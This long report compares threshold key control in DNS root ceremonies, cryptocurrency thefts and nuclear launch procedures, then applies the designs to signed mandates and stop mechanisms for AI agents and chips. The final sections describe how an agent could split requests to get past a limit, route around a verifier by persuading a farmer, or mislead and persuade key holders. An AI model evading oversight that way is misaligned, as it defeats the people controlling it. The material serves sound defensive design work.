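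The DNS root comes close to this design because its KSK may sign little except the root's key set. A narrow format would have protected Drift less, because its council needed the power to change the rules. An owner who needs that power can use one quorum for routine messages in a fixed format and a larger, slower one for rule changes. Ronin's thieves held the keys to five signatures and forged ordinary withdrawals, so only a limit on the amount would have slowed them down.

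Bybit's holders had a display independent of the altered page, but they could not easily read it. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and false requests as a wallet might have shown them and found small differences in data that most people cannot interpret. Some hardware wallets label each part of a message, but they cannot show what an instruction hidden inside another one does. One label would have shown an unusual type of operation, but this was not a clear warning because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January. A narrow message format would make an independent display much more useful, since the device could show just an amount and the recipient's name.

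A second check on the same computer adds little. In October 2024, Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, lost about $50 million after attackers infected several developers' computers. CertiK says the false transactions looked normal on screen and in a simulation meant to predict their effects. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends calculating the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer. The holders then compare every character of that hash with the one shown on their hardware wallets.

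The separate computer must start from the transaction that the holders intend to make. If it copies the message that the altered page sends to the hardware wallet, the two hashes will match and hide the fraud. The holders also need to compare every character, because the first four and last four characters of a 64-character hash contain only 32 bits. An attacker who can vary some harmless detail of a false message can match those eight characters about as quickly as he could guess the missing 32-bit piece of a cut-up key. Reading the whole hash aloud, as a Verisign representative can do at the DNS root, prevents this.

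A matching hash shows only that two messages are identical. If Drift's council members received the correct hash of a harmful transaction with a false explanation of its purpose, the hashes would still have matched. To detect the deception, they would have needed a summary from someone who could interpret the transaction and had not learned its purpose from the requester.

A delay gives someone time to do this only if they are watching. At Ronin, a 72-hour delay would have ended three days before anyone noticed the theft, so it would have needed an alarm for large withdrawals. Drift's experience suggests that any decision to shorten the delay should also have to wait for the full existing delay. Otherwise a quorum, or a thief who has deceived one, can remove the delay and act immediately.

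Cancelling a request should take fewer holders than approving it. Under a 3-of-7 rule, for example, any one holder might cancel, and five might override the cancellation if that holder is only being obstructive. For a signing root, the time allowed for cancelling usually has to come before the HSM signs, because the owner cannot recall a signature once it has left the device. It can come afterwards if the verifiers wait, as DNS resolvers do for 30 days before they trust a new root key.

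Holders with different employers would probably have prevented the Ronin theft, because the thieves would have had to break into more than one organization. They would not have helped Bybit if every holder still used Safe's page. Outside holders also know less about the owner's business and may not recognize an unusual request. A Bybit employee could have known whether the company had scheduled a transfer that day, while an outsider would have had to ask. An outside holder needs less of this knowledge to judge a message that can do less.

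### How closely people look

The evidence on how carefully holders check repeated requests is weak. The best first-hand account from these thefts is Zhou's, which covers one person and one transaction. It also leaves unclear whether the problem was inattention or an unreadable display, since he might have examined the device closely and still not understood the code. CertiK calls signing without full verification "widespread" among ordinary users, and Rivas and colleagues consider it "highly likely", but neither reports an experiment or a count. CertiK's examples, which include Radiant Capital and Bybit, are all successful thefts, so they cannot show how many false requests holders have rejected or whether people become less careful after approving many genuine ones.

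An owner can collect better evidence by sending the holders harmless false requests. CertiK recommends phishing simulations for holders, and the same approach would work for approvals. If holders catch all of 10 false requests, their true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching all of 60 lowers that limit to about 5%, and catching all of 300 lowers it to about 1%. To measure fatigue, the owner could place some tests at the start of a session and others after 20 genuine requests.

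The way a refusal is handled can matter as much as the error rate. Suppose each of six holders would wrongly approve one false request in ten, independently of the others, and three approvals are needed. If the request goes to three named holders and any refusal ends it, one false request in 1,000 succeeds. If each refusal sends the request to another holder, any three of the six can approve it, and about 16 in 1,000 succeed. It is reasonable to replace a holder who is unavailable, but if a holder objects to the message, the process should stop until someone has investigated.

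Running 60 tests at one per ceremony would take 15 years for a signing root with four ceremonies a year. Its owner could hold practice sessions between ceremonies, but holders who know they are practising may check more closely than they would at a routine signing.

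## Military split knowledge and two-person control

The officers who would launch US nuclear missiles practise far more often than the holders of a signing root. They train every month in handling codes, carrying out war orders and operating the weapon system, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. The officers must act on a genuine order and ignore a false one, and none of them can launch alone. Public directives, manuals and histories describe these arrangements in some detail, although the codes and much of the equipment are secret.

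The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". Control is divided only among the people who carry out the president's order. This division is meant to ensure that the order came from the president and that nobody else can launch, but it doesn't give anyone a say in whether the order is right.

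### What the second person must be able to do

The US armed forces call two-person control for nuclear weapons the Two-Person Concept. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies it in "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Each person needs a certificate from the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens for mental, physical and personal fitness. Each must also have completed safety training, know the task's safety requirements, be assigned to perform it and be able to detect a mistake or an unauthorized act promptly.

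A person who lacks these qualifications can enter only with two people who have them. Two people with interim certificates can't form a team, and the guard at the entrance can't count as the second person inside. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, so a supervisor doesn't have to prove intent or damage.

The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from joining a two-person team that can reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is a category of secret information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections. The rule separates knowledge of how to defeat the safeguards from the opportunity to do it.

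The corresponding rule for cryptographic keys is two-person integrity. The U.S. Air Force applies it to all Top Secret keys and the equipment that generates them. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles the material, and two combination locks on the safe that holds it. Nobody may have both combinations. If six officers need access, for example, three can learn the first combination and three the second. Of the 15 possible pairs, only the nine with one officer from each group can then open the safe.

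Launch codes have a stricter rule, which also protects against two people who conspire. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) prohibits any courier or installation team from having, at one time, any combination of codes and coding devices that reveals the information needed to launch. This rule adds split knowledge between teams to two-person control within each team.

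The rules work only if the second person pays attention. In August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, after a series of skipped or incomplete checks in which each person could assume that somebody else had looked. Airmen moved the missiles before an inspection had finished, and the ground crew did not look through the small windows that would have shown live warheads. The driver reported the missiles' numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them, and the navigator inspected only the wing with the dummy warheads.

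### How a crew recognizes a genuine order

According to public accounts, the receiver of a nuclear order checks it against secret characters that the sender also has, whereas a DNS resolver checks a signature against a public key. The receiver's copy of the characters, called a sealed authenticator, is in a package that nobody can read without visibly breaking it. Some aircrews carried theirs on paper inside a plastic card, which they would snap in half to read it.

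*Thrawn Rickle 33*, a personal essay rather than an official document, describes how teams make and distribute authenticators under continuous two-person control, without anyone learning the characters. The authorities also invalidate whole sets at random, which makes a stolen set less useful.

The following example uses invented characters to trace an order to a missile submarine.

1. The president chooses an attack option. Staff send an Emergency Action Message that names authenticator 12 and gives the characters K7QX4M.
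2. The crew decodes the message, which also identifies the forces, the targets and the time of the strike.
3. Two people open the safe and take out authenticator 12, which neither could have reached alone.
4. They break the seal and compare the characters. If the card reads K7QX4M, the order passes this check. If it reads K7QX4N, they reject the order.

According to the Naval Submarine League, the two values must match "bit for bit". Before October 1997, the captain also had to determine that the message was in exactly the right format and made sense in the circumstances. War on the Rocks reports that crews receive an unlock code for the option the president has chosen. A limited option comes with a selective code, which lets crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets.

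If each character has 32 possible values, a forger has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing all six. More computing power does not improve those odds, because the characters are random. But unlike a digital signature, the characters cannot show whether someone has changed the rest of the message, because they exist before anyone writes the order. The message needs separate protection against changes.

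The armed forces must guard the receiver's copy of an authenticator as carefully as the means of sending orders, because anyone who secretly opens it learns the characters that would make a false order look genuine to every crew with the same set. A trust anchor, by contrast, is public, and reading it does not help anyone forge a signature.

### Two officers and two launch centres

The Minuteman missile combines two thresholds. Two officers in an underground launch control centre must act together, and normally a second centre must agree.

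The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes the routine in the launch centres of Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, which no longer controls missiles. At the start of a shift, each officer put a personal padlock on a metal box that contained the launch keys. If an order arrived, both checked it against the authenticator, removed their padlocks and took their keys. According to the Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys at once. The crew would have finished the procedure in less than five minutes.

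Turning the keys together sends one "vote" from that centre. The 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016) confirms that a launch takes two different votes. The second can come from another centre or from an airborne command post.

A squadron has five centres, each with two officers on duty. Without the aircraft, a launch requires both officers at any two centres. This is stricter than a 4-of-10 threshold, because only 10 of the 210 possible groups of four officers qualify. The table compares the two rules using the rates from the earlier DNS root example, a 20% chance that each person is absent and a 5% chance that each is corruptible. Missile officers are probably much more reliable, so the figures are useful only for comparing the rules.

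| Rule | No quorum | Hostile quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers at any two of five centres | 6% | 0.006% |
| Any four of ten officers | 0.09% | 0.1% |

Grouping the officers makes a hostile quorum about 16 times less likely but a failure to launch about 70 times more likely. One absent officer disables a whole centre, which helps explain why a vote can also come from an aircraft.

Two hostile crews would also need an unlock code. Minuteman crews once had everything they needed to launch in the launch centre, but the Air Force later added a panel on which they must enter a code that comes with the launch order. Even all ten officers together therefore cannot launch without outside help.

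The requirement for a second vote has an exception. The Air Force's 1996 rules set a minimum of 30 minutes or six hours, depending on the system, for a "one-vote timer", which gives other centres time to notice and block a launch command from a single centre. This implies that one vote could eventually launch a missile if nobody cancelled it, presumably so that a crew could still carry out an order after an attack had destroyed the other centres. Wiese quotes an officer saying "One crew can't launch by themselves", which is either a simplification or a sign that the rules have changed since 1996.

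Crews that have not received an authenticated order must start blocking a launch as soon as their equipment shows an attempt. One centre can therefore cancel a lone vote, but Wiese adds that several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

If only one centre can still monitor and block a squadron's missiles, under the 1996 rules it normally loses its launch codes and keeps only the blocking code. The Air Force can restore the centre's ability to launch by bringing in operational launch panels and a second crew, and both crews must then authenticate the order. The threshold is still four officers, but the second crew no longer has the protection of a separate building.

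The crews' independence also depends on their habits. One officer may sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the authenticator container is unlocked or the blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013 two crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. At Ellsworth, an officer in one centre once answered a radio check as a colleague in another, so the colleague could listen to a football game. No missile was at risk, but the episode shows that people in separate centres may do each other favours, a possibility the formulas leave out.

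### A lock inside the weapon

Early US bombs needed less protection of this kind because the military kept the nuclear core apart from the rest of the weapon. Crews stored the cores in a hardened vault, where mechanical locks enforced a two-person rule (Crawford, 2023). Later weapons were sealed and stayed assembled, so a thief could take a complete bomb. But a sealed weapon could also contain its own security equipment.

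A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's arming system that prevents arming unless someone enters the right code. Because the lock verifies the code inside the weapon, a thief who bypasses the guards, the officers and the command network still has to defeat it. Bybit's wallet needed built-in limits for the same reason.

The lock must withstand a thief who may have weeks to take the weapon apart. Most verifiers face less of a threat from the person holding them. A DNS resolver, for example, protects its owner, who has no reason to break it. Some weapons can therefore disable their own critical parts if they detect tampering. The Department of Defense defines such controls as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Even a lock that a thief could eventually defeat gives the owner time to recover the weapon.

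Like a sealed authenticator, the warhead lock checks the code but not the identity of the person entering it. Anyone who has the code can use it, so the code needs split custody too. Minuteman also uses an unlock code, but that code controls the launch system rather than a lock in the warhead.

### Simmons and the shares sent in advance

If the code comes from headquarters, an enemy can prevent a launch by destroying headquarters before anyone sends it. Strategists call this a decapitation attack. The commander could send the code early, but this would give the crews the power to launch during a crisis, when a mistake is most likely.

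Simmons proposed a mathematical solution in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*. His employer, Sandia, develops components for US nuclear weapons. In his example, the twelve officers of a missile battery should be unable to launch in peacetime, even if all of them cooperate. In a crisis, the commander should be able to send one short number that lets any two of them launch.

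In an ordinary threshold scheme, any quorum of officers could use their shares immediately, without waiting for the commander. The commander can prevent this by withholding a number the officers need to recover the launch code. In the toy arithmetic modulo 97, suppose the launch code is 42. The commander splits a different number, 80, among the officers with a 2-of-12 threshold and keeps 59, which is 42 − 80 modulo 97. If the shares lie on the line 80 + 13x, officers 1 and 2 hold 93 and 9, and they recover 2 × 93 − 9 = 177, or 80 modulo 97. They learn nothing about the launch code from this until they have the commander's number. Once the commander sends 59, they add it to 80 and get 139, or 42 modulo 97.

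The officers can receive their shares months earlier, by courier or in person, when communications are reliable. Only one number has to reach them during the crisis. The same shares also work for a second missile with the code 20, but releasing the first missile does not release the second, for which the commander would send 37.

Standing down is harder, because the commander cannot make the officers forget 59. Simmons therefore has the missile change its code after each recall. If the new code is 20, 59 still produces 42, which no longer works. The equipment should also combine the shares without displaying the result, because an officer who has seen the 80 would not need a colleague the next time the commander sends a number.

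Simmons also considered actions whose results the holders cannot see. A country might use shared control to switch off a minefield before sending a convoy through it. A signal from the mines confirming that they are off would reveal their positions, so the holders must be able to check that they have recovered the right code before relying on it.

Two countries that control something under a treaty need another arrangement, because neither will let the other act alone. Each country can have its own team, perhaps of two people, and the action requires both teams, as with the engineers and auditors in the earlier example. The countries also need a dealer they both trust. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, call schemes that depend on such a dealer "autocratic" and describe a way to do without one.

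Simmons explicitly compares these teams to the US practice of two-person control. However, he presents the battery as a plausible example, and padlocks, separate switches and complete codes could account for the public descriptions of Minuteman, so the comparison doesn't show that missile forces adopted his schemes.

### Russia's three briefcases

TIME's 1992 article *Where Is the Football* described an arrangement closer to a true threshold at the top of a nuclear command. It reported that the former Soviet Union had three working sets of electronic controls. President Boris Yeltsin's set worked only together with one held by Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, whom the magazine called the defence minister. The Defence Ministry usually held the third, which could replace either of the others. This would be a 2-of-3 rule, under which the two military sets could be used without the president's.

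The report is short and gives no source for the rule, although it refers to Western intelligence on the location of the third set. Other accounts from the period differ. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* cites an official's description of three identical briefcases before the Soviet collapse, whose holders could all use the codes to authorize a launch, which may mean that one was enough. The article adds that the codes appeared to be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a strike, because the military held other controls. The same newspaper's *Russia Anxious to Take Over Nuclear Arsenal* reports that a secret presidential decree governed the system, and that "perhaps" a third person had the codes.

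The 2-of-3 rule is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and these accounts don't show that the briefcases used secret sharing. The chief of the General Staff also said he had changed the codes during the 1991 coup, making all three briefcases useless. If so, control depended more on who could change the codes than on the number of briefcases.

### Missile crews and the DNS root

The US nuclear forces and the DNS root both divide control so that no one can carry out a critical act alone, but most of their other choices differ.

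| | US nuclear forces | DNS root |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree to the decision | The president alone | PTI and Verisign, within a published policy |
| Who carries it out | Crews in one chain of command | ICANN and PTI staff with outside officers |
| Time available | Minutes | Months |
| Main evidence of good conduct | Vetting, training and internal inspections | Public scripts, footage and audits |
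| What is secret | Codes, plans and much of the equipment | The private key and some access details |
| Result of a false approval | Possibly irreversible within minutes | Forged records until IANA replaces the key |
| Result of a failure to act | A genuine order has no effect | Signatures expire after weeks or months |

Key ceremonies and missile launch procedures treat a holder's doubts in opposite ways. The public expects a Crypto Officer who has doubts to object during a ceremony. Missile officers may reject an order that fails authentication, but according to Wiese, the Personnel Reliability Program also screens out people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. From the president's point of view, such people are a fault in the system. The second officer therefore protects well against a rogue colleague and poorly against a genuine but mistaken order, which reaches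 every crew at once.

Choosing participants from separate organizations makes it harder for one manager to pressure them all, but assembling them takes time. IANA could wait four days for a locksmith in 2020. A missile crew might have to act before incoming missiles arrived, so its keys, authenticators and second officer must already be in the room. The armed forces rely heavily on vetting because they have no time to fly in an independent witness and because publishing footage of the crew's checks would help an enemy. Outsiders learn about lapses such as the open blast doors only if the military discloses them or a reporter finds out.

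The emergency rules also differ. If the Crypto Officers cannot come, IANA's staff may eventually drill open the boxes and use the key without them. A US missile commander may also depart from particular safety rules in an emergency, but may not use a nuclear weapon until an authenticated order arrives. The military's exception therefore keeps the final check, which means no launch is possible if the order never arrives.

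The armed forces have to guarantee authorized use of nuclear weapons as well as prevent unauthorized use. Wiese calls the first aim "positive control" and the second "nuclear surety". An extra route for an order, such as an aircraft that can replace a destroyed launch centre, helps with positive control but gives an attacker another route to exploit. The Department of Defense acknowledges that surety has limits, since its directive defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without "absolute assurance" that it will not happen.

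According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the military measures positive control as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The military does not combine this figure with the reliability of the weapons. If crews succeeded 95% of the time and weapons 90% of the time, independently, an order would take effect only about 86% of the time. The Nautilus Institute concludes that the actual overall probability is unknown.

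The DNS root can test its whole process every quarter because each ceremony is operational and resolvers check the result. Nuclear forces have to test the parts separately. In a simulated Minuteman launch, technicians replace most operational codes with test codes, pin the missile's arming devices in the safe position and disconnect the ignition cable. A separate two-person team then inspects their work. These precautions make the test safe but prevent it from exercising the complete system.

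## Applying these designs to keys that authorize AI actions

AI systems run on chips and usually act through other machines, such as servers, payment networks or motors. If the maker builds a verifier into one of these machines, it can block an action until somebody supplies a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key then has some control over the AI. Researchers have proposed this for three kinds of key:

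- rule keys sign the firmware or rules that an AI chip must follow
- licence keys allow a chip to run for a limited time
- approval keys authorize a single act by an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision

Someone who stole a rule key could lift the restrictions on every chip that trusts it, and the owner would have to replace the public key in each chip, as in a root rollover. An approval key usually covers much less, but a single action by an agent can still be irreversible.

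### Chips that enforce signed rules

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a verifier, called a provable contract, for every dangerous device, including AI chips, DNA synthesizers and military drones. A provable contract is secure hardware that allows an action only if it complies with a precise specification. Besides checking signatures, it can require a mathematical proof that a program will stay within the specification. Such a proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check, and the paper cites a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof.

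Tegmark and Omohundro say less about who would hold the keys. Changing a contract might require a vote, under rules that another contract enforces, but they do not specify who would vote. For licences, a regulator could issue digital tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them to its chips. If the tokens expire quickly, the regulator can shut the project down by issuing no more. They want to avoid giving small groups of people too much power, because an advanced AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them, but somebody still has to vote on the contracts and issue the tokens. The proposal is a research programme rather than a working system, and its open problems include proving that hardware can detect every physically possible attack.

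*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific design. A tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could, for example, count the calculations used to train a model and halt the training at an agreed limit. Like the lock inside a nuclear weapon, it has to withstand the person who possesses it, so tampering with the enclosure erases the device's secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

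The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if they carry the required signatures. The signers could range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program that checks an m-of-n rule and ignores a second signature from the same signer, a case that TUF's Python client once handled incorrectly. Adjusting a number within a permitted range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole firmware.

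Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest major states or blocs as the holders. In their basic version, all of them must sign a rule change, because a major state would probably not agree to let the others outvote it. If a change required 7 of 10 votes, for example, a state would need 4 votes to block it alone. Each set of rules expires after perhaps three months, and chips lock down if they have received neither new rules nor an extension by then.

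None of these reports describes a finished device. *Technical Options* estimates that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop one, and deployment might take two to four years if the device fits easily into existing hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual" and recommends pursuing simpler licensing mechanisms in parallel. Some commercial AI chips can already encrypt their data and prove certain security settings to other devices, which would provide a starting point.

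### Signed permission for agents

The proposals for agents are closer to existing technology, because online services already check permissions that users grant to other software. When someone lets a calendar application read their airline bookings, for example, the airline's server checks that permission through the OAuth 2.0 protocol. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this protocol to agents. The user signs a delegation token that identifies the user and the agent, limits what the agent may do, and sets an expiry time. The service checks all of this before it gives the agent access.

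South and colleagues recommend writing the limits in a form that conventional software can enforce. A language model might misinterpret a phrase such as "sensitive data", or an attacker might trick it into ignoring the limit. An AI can still draft the rules from the user's plain-language instructions, as long as the user reviews them.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds a distinction between routine and exceptional acts. A human approver signs a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do alone, what needs fresh approval and when the permission expires. Each act carries a counter and a mark showing whether the agent acted within its mandate or a person approved that specific act. If a person approved it, the approver's signature accompanies the request. The approver can sign with an ordinary passkey, the kind people use to log in to websites.

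Companies have developed similar protocols for payments. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, OpenAI and Stripe's lets agents check out, and Visa's lets merchants authenticate agents. Signed permission for agents is therefore no longer just a research idea, but these protocols cover purchases, not actions that need a quorum.

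*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a 2-of-3 rule for releasing an agent's job. The possible signers are the human customer, the customer's AI assistant and an underwriter who insures the job, and the assistant must be one of the two who sign. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release a job without the human. For a high-risk act, the owner would want the human's signature to be mandatory instead.

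### Too many acts for a quorum

A quorum that meets four times a year cannot approve every action a busy agent takes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that one user's agents could make thousands of decisions a day and warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

Suppose an irrigation district has 1,000 gates, and an AI agent adjusts each of them five times an hour, for a total of 5,000 adjustments. If three key holders each spent two minutes approving each adjustment, 500 people would have to be working at any moment. Covering nights and weekends would take about 2,100 full-time staff. Faster cryptography would not reduce that number. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which considers threshold approval for robots, notes that waiting for supervisors may take much longer than the computation.

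The DNS root has a similar problem and solves it by using the KSK only to certify the ZSK, which signs the everyday records. The irrigation district's holders could likewise certify the agent's key once a week, replacing 840,000 approvals with one. DNS resolvers accept whatever records the ZSK signs because they trust Verisign to sign the right ones. But the agent is the system under supervision, so the holders also have to limit what its key may do. They can issue a narrow, expiring mandate and have an automatic verifier check each act against it.

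### One mandate from request to expiry

The district has seven holders, any three of whom can sign. Each Monday at 09:00 they issue a mandate that lasts nine days, which leaves two days to spare if the next ceremony is late. Mandate 31 names the agent's public key and allows the agent to:

- release water through the district's gates, and do nothing else
- release at most 50 cubic metres at a time
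- release at most 3,000 cubic metres a day through each gate

Each gate has a controller, a simple computer without any AI, which stores the holders' public key as its trust anchor. On Tuesday at 14:05, the agent sends gate 417 a signed request to release 40 cubic metres. The controller checks that:

1. the holders' signature on the mandate is valid
2. the mandate has not expired, and no newer one has replaced it
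3. the agent's signature matches the key in the mandate
4. the request has a higher serial number than the last one, so nobody is replaying an old request
5. the release is within the limits

Gate 417 has already released 2,900 cubic metres that day, so this request brings the total to 2,940. The controller opens the gate.

At 14:20 the agent requests 80 cubic metres. The controller rejects the request, records it and alerts the staff. The agent then splits the release into two requests for 40 each. The controller accepts the first, which brings the total to 2,980, but rejects the second, which would bring it to 3,020.

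If a farmer needs the extra water, the holders can approve that one release. Their screens show only the gate, the amount and a deadline. They confirm the need with the farmer, because the agent might misrepresent it. If three of them sign, the controller accepts the request once, even though it exceeds the mandate.

A limit on the whole district's water is harder to enforce, because each gate has no record of how much the others have released. A central counter could issue a single-use permit for each release, but it has to reserve the water by subtracting it from the remaining total before issuing the permit. Otherwise, if only 60 cubic metres remain and two gates request 40 at the same moment, it may approve both requests. *Provable Authority* includes this kind of reservation. The counter also needs its own signing key, and a thief who stole that key could exceed the district's limit,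 though not the limits that each gate enforces.

The following Monday, too few holders attend to sign a new mandate, and mandate 31 expires on Wednesday at 09:00. The controllers then reject all the agent's requests, including any it signed before the deadline. They switch to a fixed schedule that engineers have tested, because closing the gates might make the canal overflow. The agent can resume once three holders sign a new mandate.

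Expiry works even if an attacker has cut the network, because the controllers don't need to receive a message. It does depend on protected clocks, since anyone who can set a clock back can extend the mandate. Counting hours of use instead would create a different loophole. *Technical Options* points out that the owner of an AI chip could secretly leave it idle and save up its permitted time.

A mandate's length limits how long a mistake can last. If the holders discover a mistake at a random moment, a nine-day mandate that they renew weekly has an average of five and a half days left. Under the three-month rules proposed for AI chips, the average would be about six weeks. Shorter mandates reduce the time left but require more ceremonies, so the holders also need a way to stop the agent early.

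### Stopping with fewer keys than starting

If holders can stop the agent only by refusing to renew its mandate, and renewal requires m of n holders, then stopping the agent takes n−m+1 refusals. Under a 3-of-7 rule, five holders must refuse. To let two holders stop the agent, the district would have to require six of the seven for renewal. At a 20% absence rate, renewal would then fail 42% of the time.

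A separate right to reject avoids this problem. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) applies one to proposed changes in an AI-operated system. A set number of rejections, or a single rejection by an evaluator with a veto, blocks a change no matter how many evaluators approve it. If neither side has enough votes, the system escalates the decision.

Stopping a machine that is already running is harder. Petrie and colleagues note that the owner of an AI chip could block a stop order before it reached the chip, so the only reliable way to stop the chip is to require a licence that somebody can decline to renew. The irrigation district could apply this on a shorter timescale by having a duty desk send the gates a signed "continue" message every ten minutes unless a holder had objected. The gates would reject the agent's requests if they had not received a recent message, so blocking the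 messages would stop the agent. A dishonest desk could ignore an objection, but only until the mandate expired.

The table shows the risks of different stopping thresholds, again assuming each holder has a 5% chance of being dishonest and a 20% chance of being unreachable.

| Holders needed to stop the agent | Enough are dishonest to stop it wrongly | Too few are reachable to stop it |
|---|---|---|
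| 1 of 7 | 30% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 7 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Stopping an agent should require fewer keys than starting it if the fallback is safe and restarting is easy, because a wrongful stop then does little harm, while a wrongful act may be irreversible. In the irrigation district, one holder could stop the agent for 24 hours, a second could extend the stop until the mandate expires, and three could restart it. The district could limit each holder to one 24-hour stop a month so a dishonest holder couldn't keep the agent off indefinitely.

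A low stopping threshold is more dangerous when many people depend on the system. A month on the fixed schedule during a drought could ruin crops, so holders could demand money to prevent that. Aarne and Petrie identify the same danger for AI chips. If every state must approve new rules and the old ones expire, one state can threaten to shut down everyone's chips. The threat is especially strong if that state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips.

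They therefore suggest that a majority of states, or even one, could extend the old rules. But if extensions are easy, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to future research. They also consider accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development with global consequences should have the consent of every major state. To limit the disruption, the veto could cover only the chips that developers use for research.

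### What to borrow from each template

The DNS root and the missile force offer different models for an AI mandate.

| | DNS root | Missile crews | AI mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months | Minutes | Weekly mandates, with holders on call for exceptions |
| Secrecy | Public procedures | Secret codes and plans | Public limits and records, private duty roster |
| Holders | Outsiders who can object | Officers who must carry out a genuine order | Outsiders who can object |
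| If the holders cannot approve | Staff may use the key without them | No launch | A tested fallback replaces the agent |

Weekly mandates leave enough time to involve outside holders and hold a public ceremony. Exceptions are more urgent, so some holders have to be on call, as missile crews are. They don't have to share a room if each can sign on a separate device. Because the gates check signatures with a public key, they contain no secret codes to steal.

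Key holders must be free to refuse a request that really comes from the agent, because the request can still be a mistake. This makes missile officers a poor model for the holders, since officers are expected to carry out any authenticated launch order.

For emergencies, the military rule is safer because the irrigation district can't take back water that has flooded a village, whereas IANA can replace the KSK if its staff misuse it. The district should let the mandate lapse rather than allow staff to sign for the holders. A good fallback removes most of the pressure to let staff sign. If a flood requires something the fallback does not cover, two engineers can open a gate by hand, using a control that the agent cannot reach.

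### Acts that bypass the verifier

A signature requirement controls only the acts that pass through a verifier. If the verifier is in the agent's own software, an agent that can change that software can remove the verifier. Putting the verifier in the gate prevents that, but the agent could still message a farmer and persuade him to open the gate by hand.

AI chips leave larger gaps. Petrie and colleagues expect their design to govern only the AI systems that need the most computing power, because some people will always have access to chips without a guarantee processor. The device can't detect how people use its results. For instance, a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. A developer could also evade a size limit by building one large system from several smaller models. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits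 conservatively, requiring developers to report their training runs, and using inspections and intelligence work to find violations. These measures would narrow the gaps but rely on people and institutions outside the verifier.

### Valid signatures on harmful acts

A verifier cannot determine whether an authorized act is a good idea. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes this danger for cars, where a thief with the signing keys could distribute validly signed malicious firmware to many vehicles. A mandate can also cause harm without theft if the holders set the wrong limits. If all 1,000 gates released their full daily allowance in one afternoon, every release would comply with mandate 31, but the main canal might run dry.

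Tegmark and Omohundro would also require a proof of safety. For the canal, the proof might show that no permitted sequence of releases could lower the water below a certain level. This would be much stronger than a list of separate limits, but it would depend on an accurate model of the canal and on someone thinking to include the water level. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans" formally, but they argue that proofs are already worthwhile for simpler goals, such as making it impossible to access a computer without valid credentials.

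They also make a stronger claim, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This follows only if the formal description captures the real system completely. Otherwise, the violation might be possible only in some other system that fits the same description.

### Holders whom the AI persuades

An AI that cannot forge the key holders' signatures may be able to persuade them to sign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

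The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The experiments did not involve trained key holders with a procedure to follow, so they cannot show how often a quorum would give in. But they suggest that holders should not converse with the agent, and should get any explanation from someone who has not relied on its account. Holders also need their own water measurements, because an agent that supplies their figures can mislead them without any conversation.

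An AI might also tailor its arguments to each holder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether this works. One study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. Keeping the duty roster from the agent takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is uncertain.

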